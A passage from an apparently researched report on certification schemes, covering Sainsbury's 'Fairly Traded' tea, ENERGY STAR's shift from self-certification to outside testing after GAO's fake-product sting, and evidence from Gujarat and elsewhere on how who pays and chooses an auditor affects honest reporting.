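Cadbury put the Fairtrade mark on its Dairy Milk bar in Britain in 2009. In 2016 its owner, Mondelez, announced that it would move to its own program, Cocoa Life. Mondelez argued that Cocoa Life could cover the whole Cadbury range and reach more farmers, while Fairtrade applied to only some Cadbury bars. Campaigners worried that farmers would lose Fairtrade's guaranteed minimum price. The Fairtrade Foundation, which licenses the mark in Britain, stayed on as a partner in the program, and the reference to Fairtrade moved to the back of the wrapper.

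Both schemes involve outsiders, so they rest on more than the seller's word. Unlike with Fairtrade, however, the company owns the standard and can change it. Critics suspect that companies use such programs to benefit from the movement's reputation without accepting its obligations. Ribeiro-Duthie, Gale and Murphy-Gregory (2021) call this "fairwashing" in *Fair trade governance*.

### Sainsbury's "Fairly Traded" tea

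In 2017 the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, then the world's largest retailer of Fairtrade products, replaced the Fairtrade mark on its Gold Label and Red Label teas with its own label, "Fairly Traded".

Sainsbury's told the Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates British advertising, that it created the scheme to work more directly with tea growers in Kenya, Malawi and Rwanda and to give them advice and data on matters such as drought and soil erosion. Growers would still receive a guaranteed minimum price and a premium of the same value as before. The company said its standards credited more than 70 existing certifications and covered more than most of them. According to The Grocer's *Sainsbury's fairly traded tea*, it also presented the scheme as a lower-priced alternative to Fairtrade.

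Control of the premium caused the most anger. Under Fairtrade, the growers' own committee decides how to spend it. Under the new scheme, growers would draw up plans and share them with an advisory board that Sainsbury's had set up. The Fairtrade Foundation complained that farmers would have to apply for money they had already earned. Sainsbury's denied this and said it would ring-fence each organization's money. The board would have an independent chair, and Sainsbury's employees would hold at most three of its nine seats.

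In an open letter, a group of African tea producers objected to the "power and control" that Sainsbury's wanted over them. Oxfam, Christian Aid and other charities joined them, more than 100,000 people signed a petition, and protesters gathered outside the company's annual meeting in July 2017. The charities feared that other retailers would follow Sainsbury's and that bananas, coffee and sugar would be next.

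An opinion article in the International Business Times UK put the number of affected farmers at more than 200,000. Sainsbury's described six producer organizations, most with between 3,500 and 10,000 small farmers each, which suggests a total of at most about 60,000. Campaigners may have been counting suppliers outside the pilot.

Stella Creasy, a member of Parliament, complained to the advertising regulator about the tea pages on the Sainsbury's website. She argued that "Fairly Traded" wrongly suggested a connection with Fairtrade and misled shoppers about the tea's ethical standards.

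The regulator upheld the complaint about the name because most shoppers knew of Fairtrade and might not know that other schemes existed. The "Fairly Traded" logo was plain black text in a box and could easily be mistaken for a description. It also appeared on the same page as Sainsbury's own tea with the Fairtrade mark. Clicking the logo led to an explanation, but few people would have realized this. Sainsbury's replied that "fair trade" was a generic phrase that several certifiers used, and that it had registered its own mark. The regulator still told the company to make clear in future advertisements that it ran the scheme itself.

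The regulator rejected the complaint about standards. It reasoned that shoppers would expect a "fairly traded" product to involve fair prices and decent working conditions, and it had seen evidence of a system for ensuring both. Creasy had objected that nobody independent verified the scheme. The regulator noted that the scheme might be less independent than Fairtrade but did not think this made the claim misleading.

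Much of the independent checking had not yet been done at that point. Sainsbury's said that the accounting firm PwC would examine the premium fund and that an accredited body would audit the farm standards. The regulator was judging whether an advertisement would mislead a typical shopper, which it could do from documents without establishing what growers had received. Its ruling is therefore weak evidence that the tea was fairly traded, but it does show that a company in Britain could lawfully make the claim under a standard it had written itself, if it kept some evidence and didn't imply that Fairtrade had approved.

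The scheme never spread beyond tea. In early 2021 Sainsbury's decided to move both teas to the Rainforest Alliance, another outside certifier, and called this the "natural next step for the pilot". The change was easy because nearly all of the growers already held Rainforest Alliance certificates. Alistair Smith of Banana Link, who had helped lead the 2017 campaign, called the move "a downgrade" because the Rainforest Alliance guaranteed neither a minimum price nor a fixed premium.

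The Fairtrade mark came back four years later, when Sainsbury's announced in *Brewing a better future for tea producers* (May 2025) that all its own-brand black tea would become Fairtrade that summer. The company expected the change to bring growers more than £1 million a year in premium. It gave low wages, climate change and the mistreatment of women workers as reasons for concern about the tea trade, and did not mention "Fairly Traded". Some of the old pilot's aims survived in a joint program with Fairtrade that will help growers plan for environmental and social risks.

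The conversion was complete by December 2025, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury's backs Fairtrade call for new tea supply regulations*. British sales of Fairtrade tea rose 35% by volume that year, as Tea & Coffee Trade Journal's *Fairtrade tea sales rise 35% in the UK in 2025* (2026) reports. Sainsbury's probably accounts for a good part of the increase, since it had expected to become the country's largest retailer of Fairtrade tea, but the Fairtrade Foundation also ran a national tea campaign during that period.

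## Energy labels and the move to outside testing, 1975 to 2026

Fair trade auditors work from invoices and interviews because nothing in a bag of coffee shows how much the buyer paid the farmer. Energy labels are much easier to check, because a laboratory can measure the electricity a finished refrigerator uses without seeing the factory. Even so, for 18 years the US government let most manufacturers put its best-known energy label on products that no outsider had tested.

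### What an energy rating measures

An energy rating is the result of a standard test. The US Department of Energy (DOE) writes the test procedures for most household appliances. Refrigerators get a figure for electricity use in kilowatt-hours a year (DOE 2012), while clothes washers get separate figures for energy and water.

A household could hardly spot a false rating. Suppose a refrigerator is labeled as using 400 kilowatt-hours a year but uses 440. At 17 cents a kilowatt-hour, the owner pays an extra $6.80 a year, which is easy to miss in an electricity bill.

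Laboratory tests have their own limits. Two refrigerators from the same production line differ slightly, so a regulator has to decide how many to test and how large a shortfall counts as a failure. A test procedure may also measure the wrong thing. In 2007, federal auditors found that some products had earned the ENERGY STAR label for their power use on standby, regardless of how much they used when running. *Consumer Reports* and DOE's inspector general both found that manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate test results, as Volkswagen did in its diesel emissions scandal.

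### The yellow label

The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 led to minimum efficiency standards for appliances and to EnergyGuide, a yellow label that the Federal Trade Commission administers with DOE's help. The label is compulsory for many household products and shows their energy use and yearly running cost. Even the least efficient refrigerator on the market carries one, so the label does not signal approval.

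The manufacturer supplies the numbers. Under the federal rules that CustomsMobile reprints, it must normally test at least two units of each model. It must also "certify" to DOE that the model meets the minimum standard before selling it and every year afterward. In conformity assessment, this is called a first-party declaration.

DOE could investigate and fine manufacturers, but for decades it did little. It reached its first consent decree under the efficiency standards in January 2010, 34 years after the act. Haier America had found that a defective part might have made four of its freezer models use more energy than reported, and it agreed to repair them free of charge.

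Penalties later grew, and shortly before President Trump took office in January 2025, DOE imposed a record $25 million penalty on a Chinese maker of compact refrigerators. *DOE's Energy Star Takeover and Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift*, an analysis by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, found no public sign of new enforcement cases over the next 14 months. In March 2026, DOE sued Friedrich Air Conditioning to collect a penalty from 2024. It accused the company of selling air conditioners and heat pumps for four years without first testing them properly. Three months later, DOE's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) announced a proposal to abolish home appliance mandates that, in the department's view, raise costs and limit choice.

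### ENERGY STAR on trust

The EPA started ENERGY STAR in 1992 as a voluntary label for efficient computers and monitors, and DOE became a partner in 1996. By 2009 the label covered more than 40,000 models from over 2,400 manufacturers. Products generally had to be 10 to 25% more efficient than the federal minimum.

A manufacturer signed a partnership agreement, filled in a form with the product's figures and certified that they were true. Only a few categories, such as compact fluorescent bulbs, needed results from an outside laboratory. An EPA official told the heating and cooling trade magazine ACHR News that the agency had not wanted to create a bottleneck that kept efficient products off the market.

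That worry was sensible for a small program about computer monitors, but the label came to be worth a lot of money. Federal agencies had to buy products that carried the label or that DOE had designated as efficient, and the 2009 stimulus act provided almost $300 million for rebates on labeled appliances. Homeowners could also claim tax credits of up to $1,500 for energy-efficient improvements.

Meanwhile, the EPA tested no labeled products from 1992 through 2001, according to *Energy Star* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. It tested 244 models over the next eight years, or about 30 a year. With 40,000 models on the list, a particular model had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being tested in a given year.

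Officials otherwise relied on manufacturers to test each other's products, and some did. After rivals complained about LG's refrigerators, DOE reached an agreement with the company on how to test them, and later ordered it to remove the label from some models by January 20, 2010. LG disputed the test method in court. The EPA's inspector general had already warned in 2007 that there was no evidence self-certification worked.

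### Twenty products that did not exist

From June 2009, GAO investigators tried to get the ENERGY STAR label for made-up products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how they invented four manufacturers and gave them websites, rented mailboxes and cell phones. All four became ENERGY STAR partners within two weeks. Nobody from the program called or visited them, and the program accepted two of them without looking at their websites. The firms could download the logos before the program had approved any of their products.

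The investigators then submitted 20 fictitious products, 16 to the EPA and four to DOE. Officials approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. The approved products included a refrigerator, a dishwasher, a furnace, a printer and a metal roof panel.

The best known is a gasoline-powered alarm clock called Black Gold. It was 18 inches high, about the size of a small generator, and was described as "easy on your electric bill". The EPA processed such applications automatically, and staff stepped in only if a number looked unusual. The clock's numbers looked normal, so EPA officials thought that probably nobody had read the description.

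The website for an approved "room air cleaner" showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it. A computer monitor got approval within 30 minutes, although monitors had been in the program since 1992.

Officials did ask the investigators to confirm one suspicious figure, the claim that their dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any similar product on the list. The investigators confirmed it by email without any evidence, and officials approved the dehumidifier.

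Only four of the 20 products required verification by an outside body:

| Fake product | Outside check required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilating fan | Listing by the Home Ventilating Institute | Officials asked the institute, which had never tested the fan, and rejected it |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | Results from an accredited laboratory | Rejected for lack of these results |
| Room air cleaner | File number for a safety standard on ozone | The investigators left the number blank, and officials accepted their emailed assurance |
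| Decorative light string | Results from an accredited laboratory | The investigators sent results from an invented laboratory and got no answer |

Officials approved 14 of the other 16 products and rejected none. Approval failed as a safeguard because the program checked whether the manufacturer's figures met the standard but not whether they were true. The investigators had written numbers that met the standard. Even the rule requiring outside verification failed in the case of the air cleaner, because nobody contacted the outside body.

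Officials argued that the False Statements Act warning on the application forms deterred fraud. But the warning cited the wrong title of the U.S. Code, appeared on only some product forms and was missing from the partnership agreements.

The two agencies also pointed to their tests of products in shops and to monitoring by competitors. GAO had not examined either check, and its fake products could never have reached a shop. Its test showed how easily a dishonest company could get the label, but not how many labels were false.

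### How many labels were false?

The evidence on that is mixed. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009) reports that almost all the labeled products in its sample met the standard and most exceeded it. So honest manufacturers seem to have been common, even though the program gave them little reason to fear a check.

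DOE got a worse result in 2010, when it tested 239 labeled models of seven types of appliance at independent laboratories. It first tested one unit of each model, and 44 of them (18%) missed the standard by more than 5%. DOE then tested more units of most of these 44 models and found that 12 complied. It referred 24 models, or 10% of the total, to the EPA. The remaining eight needed no further tests, for example because they were no longer on sale.

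None of the 19 water heaters missed the standard by more than 5%, but 20 of the 77 room air conditioners did. Two refrigerators missed it by more than 150%. DOE had chosen appliances eligible for the stimulus rebates, so the public was helping to pay for them.

A unit can miss the standard because of a bad part or a careless measurement as well as deliberate fraud, so the fraud rate is probably lower than these failure rates.

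### The 2011 reform

The EPA and DOE had agreed in September 2009 to require accredited laboratories and more testing of products on sale, six months before GAO published its results. The alarm clock therefore did not cause the reform, although the publicity probably made it harder to delay or dilute. The agencies were also stepping up enforcement in the weeks before the report came out. They said they had acted against 35 manufacturers in four months, according to Government Executive's *Energy Star program comes under attack* (2010).

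Since January 1, 2011, every new product has had to be tested by a recognized laboratory and approved by a certifier before it can carry the Energy Star label. Manufacturers had to sign up again on these terms by the end of November 2010. The program now has more than 20 certifiers and over 500 recognized laboratories. They handle about 13,000 products a year, according to 2025 EPA figures.

The certifiers also run the tests of products already on sale, which the program calls verification testing:

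- **Choosing the models.** Each year a certifier must test between 5 and 20% of the distinct models it has certified, depending on the type of product. The EPA can nominate up to half of them, because of earlier failures, high sales or a competitor's complaint, for example. The certifier picks the rest at random.
- **Getting the units.** The certifier takes them from a shop or warehouse where possible, and the manufacturer may not choose them. If a product is too expensive to buy or made to order, the certifier can supervise a test at the factory.
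- **Testing.** The EPA requires an independent laboratory for these tests, although the original test may have taken place in the manufacturer's own.
- **Removal.** The certifier reports a failure to the EPA within two days. Under the procedure that GAO described in 2011, the manufacturer then has 20 days to respond before the EPA decides. If the model loses its certification, the manufacturer must stop using the label on it.

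What counts as failure depends on how the product qualified. If the manufacturer qualified it on a single unit, one unit must meet the standard with no allowance for error. For products qualified on several units, such as most household appliances, EPA tells certifiers to obtain four (*ENERGY STAR Verification Testing for Certification Bodies*, 2011). Suppose the limit for a dishwasher is 240 kilowatt-hours a year. If the first unit uses 250, about 4% over, testing ends. If it uses 256, nearly 7% over, the laboratory tests the other three and determines statistically whether the model fails.

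The EPA has no special legal power to punish a company under the program, so it relies on trademark law and the partnership agreement. In 2011 an official told GAO that the EPA's decisions to remove a product were final. GAO thought that a wrongly removed product could cost an honest company a lot of sales, and recommended that the EPA consider an independent review. The EPA neither agreed nor disagreed.

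### Results and costs

EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports that certifiers tested 1,218 models in 2023 and the EPA removed 74. The compliance rate was 94%, almost the same as in 2012, when it was about 93%, judging by figures in ACHR News' *AHRI program exceeds EPA compliance rate* (2013).

The removal rate varied widely by product. Light bulbs, light fixtures and decorative light strings made up 132 of the models tested and 45 of the 74 removed, or about one removal for every three tests. All other products had 29 removals and 1,086 tests, a rate of less than 3%. These rates are approximate because some models removed in 2023 had failed in an earlier year. The EPA had already put bulb makers with many failures under closer supervision. At the end of 2024 it stopped labeling nearly all bulbs and fixtures, on the grounds that lighting in general had become efficient.

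The household appliances from DOE's 2010 tests allow a rough comparison of the years before and after the reform:

| Product | Tested in 2010 | Referred to the EPA | Tested in 2023 | Removed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators and freezers | 94 | 8 | 120 | 5 |
| Clothes washers | 39 | 2 | 19 | 1 |
| Dishwashers | 10 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| Room air conditioners | 77 | 13 | 20 | 0 |
| Water heaters | 19 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
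| **Total** | **239** | **24 (10%)** | **189** | **6 (3%)** |

The drop from 10 to 3% suggests that the reform helped, but much of it comes from room air conditioners. Without them, the rate falls only from about 7 to 4%. DOE and the certifiers also chose their samples differently, and the limits changed between the two years. DOE was enforcing its own standards more actively after 2009, which could have made manufacturers more careful even without certifiers.

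Models are certainly more likely to be tested now than before the reform. The 1,218 tests in 2023 equal about 2.7% of the 45,000 models on the list, roughly 35 times the earlier rate. Coverage is higher than that, since one test can cover a family of similar models. If a certifier tests 10% of its models each year, a model with a false claim that stays on sale for five years has about a 40% chance of being tested.

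Some testers are close to the companies they test. AHAM, the appliance manufacturers' trade association, and AHRI, its counterpart in heating and cooling, both run verification tests on 10% of each participant's models. AHRI's president boasted that its products had a compliance rate of 97.2% in 2012, four points above the average. That could mean that AHRI's members were more careful or that its tests were more lenient.

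Manufacturers pay for certification and for the later tests. GAO interviewed 23 of them in 2011, too few to represent the whole program. Almost all said taking part had become more expensive, and some small companies expected to certify fewer products, especially specialty ones. But 18 of the 23 were satisfied with their decision to join, and almost all planned to stay. Several said they needed the label to get into important shops, so for them the program was not fully voluntary in practice.

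The number of manufacturers in the program fell from over 2,400 in 2009 to about 1,500 in 2025, while the number of models rose slightly. The cost of testing may have driven out small companies, but mergers and the end of most lighting labels could also explain some of the drop. The EPA did not track how many companies chose not to sign up again in 2010.

### Europe's label without certifiers

The European Union kept self-declaration for its own energy label. Since the mid-1990s, EU law has required refrigerators, and later many other products, to carry a label ranking them from A (the most efficient) to G. The supplier has the model tested, works out its class and prints the label without needing a certifier's approval.

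Under a 2017 regulation, suppliers must also enter each model in the European Product Registry for Energy Labelling before they sell it. Anyone can look up the label there, but only regulators can see the technical documents behind it, which they can compare with their own results.

Each country's market surveillance authority is responsible for checking and can buy a product and have it tested. It normally starts with one unit. If the result misses the declared figure by more than a set margin, the authority tests three more. The American procedure for products on sale is similar, but the American system also has a step before sale.

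Failures appear to be common. DOE's 2012 report on its pilot cites research on foreign programs, including a 2008 study of EU label enforcement, and puts the usual failure rate in spot checks at about 15%. The European Commission has estimated that 10 to 25% of products on the market do not fully comply with the rules, which loses about a tenth of the expected energy savings. That range is not a test result, and products can break the rules through incomplete paperwork as well as false ratings.

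The EU label is compulsory and covers the worst products along with the best, whereas companies choose to apply for ENERGY STAR. Comparing these figures with ENERGY STAR's 6% therefore doesn't show that certifiers cut failures by half or more. The EU's seven classes also create more borderline cases, because the maker of a refrigerator that just misses class B can gain from a slightly overstated efficiency figure.

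DOE's 2010 pilot is a closer comparison. Most ENERGY STAR products then relied on their makers' figures, as European ones still do, and 18% of those tested failed the first check. DOE thought this rate was roughly in line with the foreign results. So self-declaration with few tests seems to have produced similar failure rates in the United States and Europe. More frequent surveillance might have lowered these rates without certifiers, but the American reform introduced both at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

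### The attempt to end ENERGY STAR

In 2025 the Trump administration planned to close Energy Star as part of a reorganization of the EPA, and the president's budget proposed no EPA funding for it. Lee Zeldin, the head of the EPA, told Congress that he was open to handing the program to a private organization and doubted the agency's claims about how much it had saved consumers. The EPA estimates that the program has saved more than $500 billion in energy costs since 1992.

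Supporters of closure argued that the government was not needed. Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told NPR that if people found the label useful, a private company would step in. Private kosher certification works without government approval of its standards, and private certifiers and laboratories already do most of ENERGY STAR's testing. But manufacturers had told GAO in 2011 that a replacement without federal support would be less credible.

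Industry largely opposed the plan. In April 2025, more than 1,000 manufacturers, builders, local governments and other groups signed a letter asking the administration to keep the program. Michigan Public's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026) reports that Congress then set aside at least $33,024,000 for the program in the 2026 budget, in a package that passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. The amount is slightly more than the EPA received for the program in 2024, but well below the $44.2 million of 2015.

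On March 3, 2026, the EPA and DOE agreed that DOE would take over as lead agency for ENERGY STAR. Their *2026 Memorandum of Agreement on the ENERGY STAR Program* (2026) gave them 90 days to write a transition plan, which they finished on August 28, nearly three months late. The trademark, the agreements with manufacturers and the databases will all move to DOE, and the agencies expect to complete the transfer by July 2027. They will also have to rewrite some of the program's agreements, including those with Canada, Japan and Switzerland, because DOE is not a party to them.

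The funding has not yet moved to DOE. Congress gave it to the EPA, which can transfer funds to DOE under separate agreements. In early November, more than 30 business groups led by the National Association of Manufacturers asked Congress to fund DOE directly, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

Freedman (2026), in *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*, reports that some supporters are optimistic about the move, partly because DOE has run a similar partnership for buildings. DOE also has the technical experience, since it writes the test procedures. However, DOE proposed in June to end appliance mandates.

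Testing rules remained in force in 2026, but the EPA had not worked on updating the label's specifications since early 2025, according to the transition plan quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026). The program had also lost staff, which had slowed the approval of new products.

An outdated standard can make a label meaningless even when every test result is accurate. In 2010 the EPA estimated that more than 87% of standard-sized dishwashers would meet a standard that DOE had written two years earlier and that had not yet taken effect. The EPA replaced it with a limit that it expected only 21% to meet.

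## Evidence on who pays and chooses the auditor

Kosher, organic, fair trade and ENERGY STAR certifiers all depend on fees from the businesses they inspect, and most of those businesses can choose their certifier. The evidence that this arrangement leads to false reports came mainly from scandals until economists tested it directly.

### The Peanut Corporation and the rating agencies

By March 2009, at least 691 people had fallen ill in a salmonella outbreak traced to the Peanut Corporation of America, and a congressional subcommittee wanted to know why private auditors had rated the company so highly. The company had hired a food auditing firm called AIB. Before an inspection of the Georgia plant, AIB's auditor emailed its manager, "You lucky guy. I am your AIB auditor," according to a statement by the subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, published by the news site SooToday. Stupak dated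 the email to December 2008 and said the audit ended in a "superior" rating. The trade magazine Food Engineering dates the plant's "superior" score, 910 out of 1,000, to March 2008, so one of these dates may be wrong.

Nestlé sent its own auditors to the Peanut Corporation's plants in 2002 and 2006 and rejected the company as a supplier, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009). Stupak concluded that auditors saw different things when the Peanut Corporation wasn't paying them.

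He may well have been right, but the audits were years apart, and AIB's was a basic one. It cost about $1,000, compared with $20,000 to $30,000 for AIB's most thorough audit, according to Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around*. The company also hadn't told its customers or the Food and Drug Administration about positive salmonella tests. A cheap audit with advance notice could have missed the problem no matter who paid for it.

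In a report for the Associated Press, Alonso-Zaldivar (2009), in *Private inspections of food companies seen as weak*, compared the case to the mortgage meltdown, in which the sellers of worthless securities had paid the credit rating agencies that graded them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite two studies that connect biased ratings to business interests:

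- Griffin and Tang (2011) looked at one agency's ratings of securities made from bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades.
- Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

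### The Gujarat experiment

Neither study could randomly assign companies to one kind of rater. Duflo and colleagues did this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the High Court there had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's pollution and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

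Control plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported, even though the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports and an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

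The sample consisted of all 473 small and medium-sized plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed this kind of audit. The researchers left 240 of them to hire auditors as before and put the other 233, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks of the audit.
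- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also remeasured pollution at a sample of the ordinary plants, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles from factory boilers, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. If the plants had been aiming to comply narrowly, the engineers would have found the same cluster just below the limit.

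The table covers all eight pollutants. It is calculated from the researchers' estimates, so the figures are approximate.

| System | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to engineers | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hires and pays the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29% |
| Random assignment, pooled pay and rechecks | 67% | 62% | 5% |

False passes fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at a plant under the new system, so better auditors do not explain the drop.

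About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at these plants was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at ordinary plants. Most of the drop was in water pollution. The difference was partly due to a few very dirty ordinary plants, and it shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the cuts came from plants far above it.

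Those plants risked the most from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities more than 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. A plant slightly over the limit could therefore accept an honest report with little risk of either threat.

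### Which part made the difference?

The experiment doesn't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every plant under it got all the parts at once. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and the researchers doubted that some parts would work alone. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a generous fixed fee doesn't stop it from choosing a lenient one. Without rechecks, an assigned auditor could take a bribe on top of the fee.

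Two comparisons suggest that accuracy-based pay and rechecks improved reporting. The pollution levels that auditors reported at plants under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, just as accuracy began to affect pay. Audit firms that had recently been through a recheck also reported more accurately at ordinary plants, where they had previously had no reason to expect one. Neither comparison was randomized, so something else could have changed at the same time. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an audit firm about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while its average pay rose by only 21,000.

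The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They also warned that the results might fade after two years, for example if the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

Gujarat's regulator approved the changes in 2012 and, with the court's permission, introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015. It left out the independent rechecks, which were still missing in 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by the organization that helped fund the study. Officials reviewed the reports themselves instead, so the state adopted a version of the reform that nobody had tested. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the reform but continued to let plants certify their own compliance.

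In August 2025 the national government issued rules that also assign auditors at random. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out that a government officer's report prevails if the officer and the auditor disagree, and that nobody has to publish the audits. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system still needs a pooled fee, so that plants do not pay their auditors directly.

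### What makes inspectors lenient

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) is the largest study of factory audits. It covers 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. One auditing company carried out all of them, mostly for Western brands checking their suppliers, and found an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The researchers compared each factory with itself over time to see whether the number of violations depended on which auditors came and who paid.

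- When the team included someone who had audited the factory before, it recorded 4% fewer violations, even after allowing for factories' tendency to improve between audits.
- When the supplier or its agent paid instead of the buyer, the team recorded 8% fewer.
- Each extra training course that the best-trained team member had taken added about 0.14 violations, so seven more courses meant roughly one more violation.
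- Mixed teams recorded 7% more violations than all-male teams.

Nobody rechecked these factories, so the study shows how many violations auditors recorded, not how many they missed. The effect of payment is also far smaller than the gap in Gujarat. This may be because the buyer usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid could not easily switch to a more lenient auditor. Letting suppliers choose the auditor may do more damage than having them pay the fee. But the data come from a single auditing company, so they cannot show what happens when suppliers shop around among several.

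Car inspections are better suited to that question, because drivers in many places can take their cars to any private station. They want to pass, and most of the harm from a dirty exhaust falls on other people. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. But an additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, from a base of 93%.

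Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, think the New York effect was small because the market was already crowded and many stations were already lenient. In Chile the government limits the number of stations, and about half of the local markets in their study had only one operator. In more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old, the chance of passing at an existing station rose by nearly 10 percentage points after a rival arrived. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so the station turned away about half as many polluting cars. The change was largest where the station had no competitors before.

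They also found that air pollution rose by about 20% in these markets, which seems like a lot for a few more old cars passing inspection each year. Extra traffic could account for part of the increase, because the government mostly added stations where the number of cars was growing. The pass rates are stronger evidence because the researchers tracked the same cars at the same stations.

Stricter legal limits may not help if testing stations can adjust their results. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. The number of test results also dropped abruptly at the legal threshold, much like the pollution readings in Gujarat.

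### Ways of paying an auditor

Each possible payer has its own reasons to want, or not to want, an accurate report.

| Who pays | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The audited firm | The business that profits from the certificate covers its cost | The firm can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one |
| A common pool | The auditor's income doesn't depend on the result | Somebody must collect the money, set the fee and assign the auditors |
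| The government | The inspector has no client to lose | Budgets are often small, and officials can take bribes |
| An insurer | It loses money if a bad product passes | It only cares about harm that leads to claims |
| The buyer | It usually wants to know what it is getting | Each buyer has to pay for its own audit, which small buyers can't afford |

Client fees are the most common arrangement, and some rules make them safer. Underwriters Laboratories, for example, charges the same for a pass or a fail. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required companies to pay for ratings upfront. Upfront payment protects the agency's fee for the current job, but the client can still choose another agency next time.

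Pooled fees solve that problem if someone other than the audited company also assigns the auditor. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for them, but its pool came from research funds, so it did not test whether plants would pay into one. Plants might well resist, as New York's poultry dealers resisted kosher supervision in 1934. The fee also has to cover the cost of the work, or auditors will be tempted to invent readings again.

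Government inspectors can be stricter than private ones. In California, they failed cars more than twice as often as private stations did, according to a 1998 study by Hubbard that Barahona and colleagues cite. But government inspectors can be too few or corrupt, as New York's kosher inspectors were between the world wars. Gujarat's courts ordered private audits because the regulator's own inspections seemed to be failing.

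Insurers can be a good source of funding for certification where a fault causes an expensive accident, which is why fire insurers supported the early work of Underwriters Laboratories. They have little reason to pay for checks on organic carrots or fair trade coffee, because false labels on those products don't lead to insurance claims.

Nestlé's audits of the Peanut Corporation show that a buyer can find problems by auditing a supplier itself, but Nestlé's findings did not stop other food companies from using the peanuts. If each buyer pays for a separate audit, the supplier also has to go through the same inspection many times. Some buyers may prefer not to look too closely at a cheap supplier.

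### Can reputation keep client-paid auditors honest?

Defenders of client fees argue that a certifier caught lying loses the trust that makes its certificate worth buying. That risk probably helps explain why the big kosher agencies are reliable.

A few of Gujarat's auditors had good reputations. A companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), found that the more accurate auditors appeared to earn more from both audits and consulting, though the pay estimates are imprecise. Their clients also incurred fewer costly penalties. The researchers suspect that these auditors used their good name to protect selected clients from the regulator. If so, an auditor can build a reputation by reporting honestly on most clients and then sell the protection that reputation gives to a few.

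An auditor can also become known for being lenient. In Chile, pass rates at vehicle inspection stations started to rise at least two quarters before a new competitor opened. Barahona and colleagues think the existing stations were already trying to attract drivers by making it easy to pass.

Having companies compete for a whole market might avoid this. Barahona and colleagues propose that the government auction each area to a single inspection company. The company would have no rival to lose drivers to, and it would risk losing its concession if it cheated. They estimate that the longer inspections would cost drivers only about $3 each. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives, but add that recent American experience suggests auditors do not stay honest without a regulator, even in very concentrated markets.

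## Federal organic certification and its frauds, 1990 to 2026

American organic certifiers earn their income from fees charged to the farms they inspect, but since 2002 the National Organic Program, part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), has supervised them. It decides who may certify and can remove a certifier that does the job badly. The largest organic fraud in American history still went on for years under this supervision.

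### The 1997 proposal and the final rule

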